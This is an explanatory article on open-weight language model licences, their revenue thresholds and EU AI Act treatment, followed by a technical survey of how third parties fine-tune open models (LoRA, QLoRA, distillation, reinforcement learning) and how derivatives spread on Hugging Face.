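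Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 has a much milder condition. Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* quotes the clause that Moonshot adds to the MIT text. It requires a commercial product to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, or to its employees. This restriction also applies to versions that other people have modified.

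A threshold means little without knowing whose revenue counts and over what period:

| Model | What counts | Threshold | What the company must do above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Users of all the group's products, at release | 700 million a month | Get Meta's permission |
| Kimi K2 | Users or revenue of one product | 100 million users or $20 million a month | Display the model's name |
| Devstral 2 | Revenue of the whole company | $20 million a month | Stop using the model under this licence |
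| MiniMax M3 | Revenue of the products concerned | $20 million a year | Get MiniMax's permission |
| Kimi K3 | Revenue of the whole group, if it sells access to models | $20 million a year | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Revenue of the whole group, if it sells access to models or an AI work assistant | $50 million a year | Get a separate licence from Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 | Revenue of the whole group, if it sells access to models | $10 billion a year | Pass Zhipu's security review |
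| Muse Spark Open | Revenue of the whole company | $20 million a month | Get a separate licence from Meta |

A product that earns $3 million a month, or $36 million a year, is far below Kimi K2's threshold but above MiniMax M3's.

### How the Kimi K3 licence works in practice

The K3 licence of July 2026 keeps the display rule and adds a rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let others access or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that use the model only within particular features, and services that only pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere.

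If any company in a group runs such a business and the group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose". How much it earns from K3 makes no difference. The following cases show the effect. The first is Zhou's example:

| Company | What it does with K3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up that earns $19 million a year from selling access to models | Sells access to K3 | No agreement needed |
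| A hosting firm that earns $12 million a year, in a group that earns $30 million | Sells access to K3 | Needs an agreement, because the group's revenue counts |
| A cloud company that earns billions and sells access to other models | Builds K3 into its own photo editor | Needs an agreement, even though it doesn't sell access to K3 |
| A software company that earns $50 million a month from an accounting program and doesn't sell access to models | Answers users' questions inside the program | No agreement needed, but must display "Kimi K3" |
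| The same cloud company | Lets its staff search internal documents | Exempt as internal use |

A company that uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner is exempt from both rules. The exemption for internal use ends as soon as outsiders receive the model's output. If the cloud company's staff used K3 to write letters to customers, the company would probably need an agreement. General chatbots are hard to classify because their users can type anything but normally can't change the model's settings or its training data.

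A licence for one version doesn't automatically cover the next, so a company that switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro has to check the new terms.

### Stricter terms for large models

In 2025, many Chinese developers adopted the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, trace this to DeepSeek, which had used a custom licence for V3 and then chose MIT for R1. In 2026, several of the same developers moved away from these licences for their largest models.

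MiniMax changed its terms twice. In April, the licence for M2.7 forbade all commercial use without written permission. In June, after users complained, the company allowed M3 in products with up to $20 million in annual revenue if their makers displayed "Built with MiniMax M3" and sent a single notice. The M3 licence also prohibits certain uses.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max restricts hosting companies and makers of rival "AI Work Assistants", which it defines as programming or office products such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. Translation and shopping apps are exempt. Alibaba dropped the revenue threshold for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model from late August, so even small companies in either business need permission to use it commercially.

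Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which it advertised as "technical access without borders", as SemiAnalysis records. In August it released GLM-5.3 under a custom licence that requires companies above a $10 billion threshold to pass a security review. Zhipu decides the scope of the review. Brand and Lambert object that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", whereas the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. The same group of companies might therefore be above the threshold under one text and below it under the other.

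Google, by contrast, replaced the custom licence of earlier Gemma models, which listed prohibited uses, with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Nvidia also moved its Nemotron models to a standard licence. Brand and Lambert reported in September that Meta had switched to Apache 2.0 as well, but in October Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under custom terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes these as "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

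A model's size predicts its licence better than its developer's country does. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash kept standard licences, while their larger relatives got custom ones. The news site Forkast sees this as a deliberate strategy in which small models attract developers and large ones bring in money once those developers have grown. It reports 38,800 downloads for Alibaba's flagship and attributes most of the community's use to the 27B model. But the licence may explain little of this difference, because hardly anyone has the hardware to run the flagship, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

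A licence can also exclude whole countries. In August 2026, MiniMax released H3, a video model whose public licence doesn't apply in the United States, the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Zhou reports that a MiniMax representative blamed the American exclusion on a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and that the company attributed the other exclusions to changing regulations. People in these places can apply for permission, and Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that they can also pay to use H3 through MiniMax's service. Tencent had excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea in licences for its earlier Hunyuan models.

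### Why developers want a share of hosting revenue

Running open models for customers has become a large business, and under a permissive licence the model's developer earns nothing from it. MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp had the same problem when cloud companies sold their open-source software as a service, and all three changed their licences, with mixed results. Willison notes that Elastic and the database company Redis later returned to open-source licences.

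Moonshot had particular reasons not to close its models. The newsletter Interconnected reports that the first Kimi model was closed and poorly received, while the later open ones made the company known abroad. Moonshot also has too little computing power to serve everyone, and had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out, so it needs other companies to host the model. The new licence lets it ask them for a share of the income. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the bank thinks other Chinese labs might do the same.

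So far there is little evidence of large revenue. The American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted Microsoft, Amazon and Google to share up to 30% of K3 revenue with it. The talks with the three companies were still at an early stage in August.

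The effect of the $20 million threshold depends on the market. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. But in China, the largest independent seller of model access, SiliconFlow, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. Zhou concludes that the threshold affects only large groups there, such as Alibaba and Baidu.

DeepSeek and Zhipu show that a developer can earn money in other ways. In August, DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence and announced on the same day that its own peak price would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, its founder believes that other hosts can't match DeepSeek's costs. However, the price rise makes it easier for them to compete. Zhipu earned 74% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own systems.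 When it raised its online prices by 83% in early 2026, use still grew by 400%.

Critics warn that custom licences may drive users away from a developer's models. Willison argued in 2025 that Llama's licence was just restrictive enough to make people choose a competitor. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Meta's new licence an unnecessary risk, partly because its conditions also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on it. But he concedes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt.

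Interconnected points out a danger specific to Chinese developers, which is that Moonshot's attempt to earn money from American hosts makes K3 easier for the US government to restrict than a model under the MIT licence. If an American company simply downloads a file, US law may treat this as an exempt transfer of information, which the government would find hard to prohibit. A signed contract with Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, and the government could block it under its rules on technology from foreign adversaries or make it illegal by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

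### The European Union's exemption

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't need to appoint a representative there.

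To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use of the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list terms that disqualify a model:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on distributing the model or parts of it;
- restrictions that depend on the number of users;
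- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for certain uses.

MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW contain none of these terms. The first LLaMA and ChatGLM-6B licences would fail because of the first term, and Llama 2's because of the third. K3's rule for hosting companies is the kind of condition the fourth describes. Kimi K2 is less clear, because the guidelines accept a duty to credit the developer but K2's duty depends on size. BLOOM's licence is also borderline. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions for safety, which might cover its ban on harming minors, but its ban on all medical advice is much broader.

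A permissive licence is not enough for the most powerful models. As Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, stresses, the exemption stops where frontier models begin. It doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and Zhipu pre-trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* rule gives

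$$6\times40\times10^{9}\times28.5\times10^{12}\approx6.8\times10^{24}$$

This is about two thirds of the limit, before counting post-training. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. Developers of the largest models therefore lose little under the Act by choosing a custom licence. The choice matters more for medium-sized models, but even for these the exemption removes only some of the paperwork.

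### Enforcement and lost terms

Developers have rarely enforced these conditions. Lambert writes that almost no one follows the display rules of Llama and Kimi, and he expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations of its Muse licence, which no court has tested. Copies of the first LLaMA weights appeared online about a week after the release. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the files remained available elsewhere.

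The legal basis for licensing weights is also uncertain. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can be liable for copyright infringement. That reasoning applies only to copyrighted material. Copyright protects works that people create, but an automated process calculates a model's weights, so courts may decide that weights are not covered. The licence would then work only as a contract, and might not bind someone who got the file from a third party without agreeing to the terms.

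Moonshot has other ways to persuade large hosts to follow the licence. DigitalOcean's agreement includes technical help with running the model and early access to the next one, which a company that ignored the licence would not get. When K3 came out, Willison found seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The matching prices could be due to hosts sharing their revenue with Moonshot, but also to the high cost of running such a large model.

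People who build on a model often leave out its licence conditions. Someone might fine-tune K3 and upload the result with an MIT label. A hosting company that downloads this version would still be subject to the K3 licence, which covers derivatives, but would have no warning of it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. The study compared licence texts, so it doesn't measure how often anyone then did something the original licence forbids. Users still can't rely on a derivative's label and have to check the licence of every model it came from.

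## How third parties fine-tune an open model

Permission to modify a model is of little use without the hardware to do it. Recent adaptations have taken from half an hour on one GPU to 12 hours on 64 GPUs. A team can train every parameter or only a small set of added parameters, and the model can learn from example answers, raw text, another model's output or automatic scores.

### Full fine-tuning

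Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. It uses the same procedure as the developer's own supervised fine-tuning, but with the team's requests and responses as the training data.

A common set-up uses the Adam optimiser, an algorithm that decides how far to move each parameter. It stores two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which it should move), four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages that set the size of the step. For LLaMA-7B this comes to

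$$6.7\times10^{9}\times(2+2+4+4+4)\approx107\ \text{GB}$$

before counting activations, the intermediate results that training has to keep. The same model runs in 13 GB.

Full fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the team didn't mean to change. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on tasks from four customers of their company, Baseten. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval, a general test of following instructions. Its score fell to 0.73 after two passes through the 5,000 examples for a customer support task, and to 0.34 after eight. Training on one customer's task also lowered the average scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44.

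### LoRA and QLoRA

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the released matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns and the rank *r* is 16, *A* has 16 rows of 8,192 numbers and *B* has 8,192 rows of 16. Training adjusts these 262,144 numbers instead of the 67 million in *W*, or 0.4% as many. The correction reduces the token's list to 16 numbers and then expands it back to 8,192, which limits what the correction can express. The constant *α* sets the correction's strength. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

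Only *A* and *B* need gradients and running averages. In QLoRA, the frozen weights are also quantised to four bits. With rank 16 on every matrix in LLaMA-7B's layers, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Trained numbers | Frozen weights | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | None | 107 GB |
| LoRA | 40 million | 13.4 GB | 14 GB |
| QLoRA | 40 million | 3.4 GB | 4 GB |

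The saving in computation is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because the training signal still has to pass back through the frozen matrices. The trained part, called an adapter, is a small separate file, so a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and use many adapters with it.

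An adapter trained with QLoRA can be merged into the compressed weights to make a single file, but its corrections are often smaller than the steps between four-bit values, so rounding can erase them. Keeping the adapter separate avoids this but adds a little computation for every token.

### BTL-3, an adapter for coding agents

BTL-3, a 2026 model for coding and tool use, is a rank-32 adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Bad Theory Labs' model page, *BTL-3*, lists the adapter file at 934 MB, whereas the base model needs 54 GB at 16 bits. The adapted matrices listed on the page, combined with the base model's dimensions, give 233 million trained parameters at four bytes each, or 0.9% of the model. The page also specifies the exact version of Qwen3.6-27B to download, because an adapter trained for one set of weights doesn't fit another.

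BTL-3 solved 95.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but only 26.4% of those in BigCodeBench-Hard. Raschka takes BTL-3's strong results as a sign that LoRA is still useful in 2026, but they are weak evidence because Bad Theory Labs publishes no scores for the unmodified base model, which was already good at coding.

*qwen3.6 27b lora 500k da20 t1t3 ep2* describes a second adapter for the same base, trained in only 34 minutes on a single 80 GB GPU with one pass through about 860 examples. Like BTL-3, it has rank 32, but it trains only 159 million parameters. That count exactly matches an adapter that skips the attention matrices in the base's 48 Gated DeltaNet layers. BTL-3 includes those matrices. Their names differ from those in ordinary attention, so a list of targets written for an older model can miss them.

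### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate for each. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. On instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, apparently because they had reached their capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

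LoRA matches full fine-tuning only with certain settings. The adapter has to cover the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the model's parameters. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, and large batches reduced its performance more.

O'Neill and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine dense models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower prediction error in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. LoRA did as well or better on the customers' own tests. The benefit of increasing LoRA's rank levelled off at about 64. IFEval scores fell by similar amounts with both methods, so LoRA did not protect against forgetting.

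O'Neill and colleagues' best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times their best rate for full fine-tuning. Their result may differ from Thinking Machines Lab's partly because they lowered the rate during training, while Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. The customer data was also unusually clean, because another model had revised every response until it passed the customer's test.

LoRA does less well when there is a lot to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training.

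### Continued pre-training

A team can teach a model a new language or field by resuming next-token training on raw text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, a language that made up less than 0.005% of the model's original training data. They trained all parameters on 32 GPUs and compared training on Basque alone with training on a mixture containing 20% English.

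They also wrote a test that doesn't require knowing any particular language. The model sees a few lines such as "12, 40, 7: 40" and has to work out the rule, which in this example is that the answer is the largest number. In other versions, the answer is the smallest number or the only even one.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on Basque | Basque exams and quizzes | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
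| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| English in the first tenth of training only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |

With Basque alone, the model learned to predict Basque text almost as well but could hardly use the language. Its score on the pattern test fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. The prediction error alone would not have revealed this damage. The order of the last two rows suggests that English matters mainly at the start, when the parameters change fastest.

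The effect was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which was already better at Basque. It reached 55.8% with English text and 54.8% without it. LoRA on Basque text alone preserved the pattern skill in Llama 2 but barely improved the Basque scores.

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) moved parts of a retrained Gemma 3 4B back towards their original weights to find which layers were responsible for the forgetting. Moving the middle layers back recovered the most reading comprehension, but the effect on translation varied with the language and direction.

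Elhady and colleagues kept Llama 2's vocabulary. A team can also add tokens for the new language, but the new tokens' embeddings start without useful values. For Llama 2 7B, 20,000 new tokens add 164 million parameters, four times as many as the rank-16 adapter in the earlier example. Extending the vocabulary makes sense for a team with billions of tokens of text, but much less sense for one with a few thousand examples.

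### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, writes the training examples for a smaller one, the student. Developers collect questions, have the teacher answer them with its reasoning written out, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune the student on the rest.

DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025 with R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. It used about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them with reasoning, to train Qwen and Llama models by supervised fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek reported these scores on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems:

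| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the Qwen 32B base, but the resulting model scored only 47.0% on AIME. Distilling a stronger model into a small one worked better and took less compute. However, the small model also tends to reproduce the stronger model's mistakes and habits, and some licences forbid distillation.

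### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

When a program can check the result, a team doesn't need model answers at all:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each one, for example 1 if the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of the others less so.

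If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score's difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing, so the base model must already answer correctly some of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics when the model was trained on right-or-wrong scores. It attributes this to how little information the scores contain, which even a small adapter can hold. Each score provides at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters.

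For tasks like advice or creative writing, teams usually train a second model to score the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checkable rewards wherever possible, because they take almost no compute and always give the same answer the same score, while training can exploit flaws in a learned score. But checkable rewards may not improve a model on other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both ways. Training on checkable mathematics problems raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 26.0 to 27.2, while training with a learned reward on chat requests raised it to 45.9.

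Teams often combine methods. Raschka gives the example of Cisco's Antares 1B, a small IBM Granite model further trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for cybersecurity work in a terminal.

### Why Qwen gains more than Llama

The same reinforcement learning often helps Qwen models far more than Llama models. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the same mathematics problems with the same settings. Qwen's answers gradually became longer and its scores clearly rose. Llama began to state an answer immediately and then repeat itself until the 4,096-token limit, and its scores hardly improved.

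Wang and colleagues then trained the Llama base model on another 220 billion tokens, mostly from carefully filtered mathematical web pages. After the same reinforcement learning, their best version matched Qwen2.5-3B, so the difference came largely from the models' earlier training data. Closing the gap took about a tenth of the computation used to pre-train LLaMA-7B, and most third parties don't have that much available.

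Some of Qwen's advantage comes from having memorised benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Neither completed any of the problems published after Qwen2.5. The same Qwen model could also complete some AIME 2024 problems, which casts doubt on DeepSeek's comparison of its distilled models.

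Memorisation of MATH-500 would explain why Qwen improves on that benchmark even when the rewards are random. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards brought reliable gains on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-8B improved even when training rewarded wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that memorised test problems can't be the whole story. They applied the same reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and used synthetic problems:

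| Checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of general pre-training (3.9 trillion) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into a more selective data mixture | Also large | 26.8 points |

The gains from random rewards were erratic. Four of the eight runs at the last checkpoint produced most of the average gain, and at some later checkpoints random rewards made the model worse. The gains from correct rewards are more useful to a team choosing a base model. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so a base's current score is a poor guide to how well it will respond to training, and a short trial run is a better one.

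Extra training before reinforcement learning doesn't help every base model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), additional supervised training lowered the scores of the Qwen3-8B base model.

### Fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models

Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model can also cause router drift. It changes the vectors that reach each router, and a small change in an expert's score can send a token to a different expert, which has learned something different. Freezing the router's weights doesn't fully prevent this, because its input still changes.

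Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested the main choices on Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. They used two tasks, mathematics and recognising what a user wants, and repeated each run three times. With similar numbers of trained parameters, the averages were:

| What they trained | Task accuracy | Change on MMLU-Pro |
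|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61.7% | −10.4 points |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | −1.8 points |
| Experts and router | 68.1% | −2.0 points |
| Experts only | 68.6% | −3.3 points |

Training the router as well brought no average gain on the tasks. Adding a correction inside each expert's own matrices was a still better compromise. Even at rank 1, it reached 68.5% on the tasks and left MMLU-Pro slightly higher than before. The load-balancing penalty that developers use in pre-training lowered task accuracy, to 58.6% at its strongest setting. A narrow task may need only some of the experts, and the penalty forces tokens towards the others.

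Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than their fine-tuning results might suggest. O'Neill and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, responded to fine-tuning like a dense model with about 8.5 billion. A rank-64 adapter on all its experts had 2.6 billion parameters.

Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 16 TB of memory, or 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. Storing frozen weights alone takes 25 of these GPUs at 16 bits per weight, or seven at four bits.

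The largest documented case is a test on Kimi K3. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes reinforcement learning with a rank-32 adapter on 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. A four-bit copy of the model generated answers, and a 16-bit copy was used for training. The two copies didn't fit in memory together, so they alternated. Separate adapters for all three matrices of every expert would add about 53 billion parameters. Sharing one of each adapter's two factors among a layer's 896 experts reduces this to about 24 billion, almost as many as Qwen3.6-27B has in total.

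In 12 hours, K3's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30. This shows that the method works at that size, but the rise may overstate the gain in mathematical ability. LMSYS counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so part of the rise may come from shorter answers.

### How a small team might proceed

Suppose a company with one 80 GB GPU wants a model that sorts letters from Basque customers and drafts replies.

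1. It sets aside a few hundred real letters with good replies as a test and tries several unmodified models on them. Fine-tuning may turn out to be unnecessary. One of Baseten's four tasks barely improved, because the models were already good at it.
2. It counts how many tokens each model needs for the letters, and reads the licences.
3. It picks a size. A dense 27-billion-parameter model leaves room for a LoRA adapter at 16 bits. A mixture-of-experts model of similar total size would run faster but probably gain less from the training.
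4. It starts from the chat version, which already follows instructions. The base version makes more sense for continued pre-training on billions of tokens. For reinforcement learning it depends on the family: *Where and What to Reward?* used the instruction-tuned Llama because the small base didn't follow instructions reliably, while many experiments with Qwen start from the base.
5. It trains a rank-32 or rank-64 adapter on all the matrices in the layers, tries a few learning rates and stops after one or two passes. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's experiments with free software. If memory is short, QLoRA is an option. The developer of *naestro agi3 27b*, a game-playing model, used it with rank 16 on Qwen3.6-27B.
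6. It compares the result with the unmodified model on the letters, on a general test and on requests that the model should refuse. If the replies are still poor, new examples help more than extra passes. In Baseten's tests, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered the prediction error every time, by 16% on average.
7. It considers reinforcement learning only for the sorting, where a program can check the answer.
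8. It stores the adapter together with the exact version of the base, and repeats the tests before moving to a newer one, which will need a new adapter.

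## What has been built on open models

Fine-tuning is now cheap enough that people have published huge numbers of modified models, and companies use them in home rental, food delivery and programming. Developers also reuse open models without starting from their weights, by copying a design or by training on text that another model generated.

### Weights, designs and outputs

Stanford researchers released Alpaca in March 2023, less than three weeks after LLaMA came out. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples. Generating the data cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight GPUs. In the researchers' blind comparisons, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89. The test was small and run by Alpaca's own developers, but it showed that turning a base model into a usable assistant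 took little money or training time.

Vicuna followed at the end of the month. A team from several American universities fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, and later the 7B model, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Vicuna therefore learned to handle follow-up questions as well as single requests. The team reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4 on only 80 questions.

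Recent derivatives start from newer models. Cisco built its cybersecurity model Antares from IBM's Granite 4.0 1B and also offers a version with 0.3 billion parameters. Nous Research tuned Qwen3.8-27B. The model-hosting company Fireworks made a version of Kimi K3 that writes shorter reasoning, so each answer takes fewer tokens.

Copying only a model's design costs far more than reusing its weights, because the new model has to learn everything from its own data. The German-English model from July 2026 uses the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano but was trained from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens, so its developers could choose all the data themselves.

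GLM-5 combines DeepSeek's sparse attention with Zhipu's own weights. Raschka describes Motif-3-Beta, a South Korean model, as partly based on DeepSeek V4. Its developers borrowed DeepSeek's hyper-connections. They also adapted its compressed attention by sorting the heads into groups and subtracting a learned noise signal in each. Upstage, another South Korean company, took Kimi Delta Attention from Moonshot. Copyright doesn't protect an idea in a technical report, so none of these companies needs a licence for the design unless a patent covers it.

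Training on a model's outputs, known as distillation, requires neither its weights nor its design, so it works with closed models too. Alpaca and Vicuna combined Meta's weights with text from OpenAI's models. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models. The report concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that distillation helps Chinese companies but doesn't solve all their problems, and that new rules against it wouldn't decide how the two countries compare. Outsiders can hardly settle how much distillation contributes, because the resulting model has its own weights and developers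 don't have to disclose where their training text came from.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Anyone who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the model it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models of all types. Each link leads from a parent model to a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, which combines the weights of several models.

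The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models in five generations. Thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tuned versions derive directly from IBM's original. Only two of these 18 models, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own. Quantised copies rarely lead to further models because people make them to run a model on smaller hardware, not to develop it.

Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with their fine-tuned children. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases, usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, even where the parent's terms might not allow that. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes were overwhelmingly towards English. The children's documentation was about half as long as their parents', and roughly 30% of derivatives had pages containing wording such as "automatically generated".

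These findings describe how developers label their models, which may differ from how the models behave. If a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text and tags it "English", the model may retain its Spanish. The trees also leave out models whose makers didn't fill in the tag, and commercial products that nobody uploaded.

### Qwen, Llama and the download counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models from the main developers. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million, and by March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama had 476 million.

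Qwen accounts for about 82% of the Chinese total. Without it, Chinese models would have had roughly 200 million downloads, fewer than Llama alone.

The change was even larger among derivatives. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Lambert and Brand exclude models with five downloads or fewer and copies repackaged for home computers, but their data still includes some spam, which they say caused most of a spike in June 2024.

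Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found a much closer race. They studied 851,000 models of every type, including image generators and small text classifiers:

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of major language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of new derivatives of these models, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | Lambert and Brand |
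| Share of downloads of all types of model released in the past year, August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Longpre and colleagues |

The two studies mostly differ in what they count. In the last row, over half of the downloads belong to individuals and international online groups. Many of these groups repackage other developers' models, and the largest, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of the downloads. If someone downloads a Qwen model that this group has compressed, the download counts for the group and not for China.

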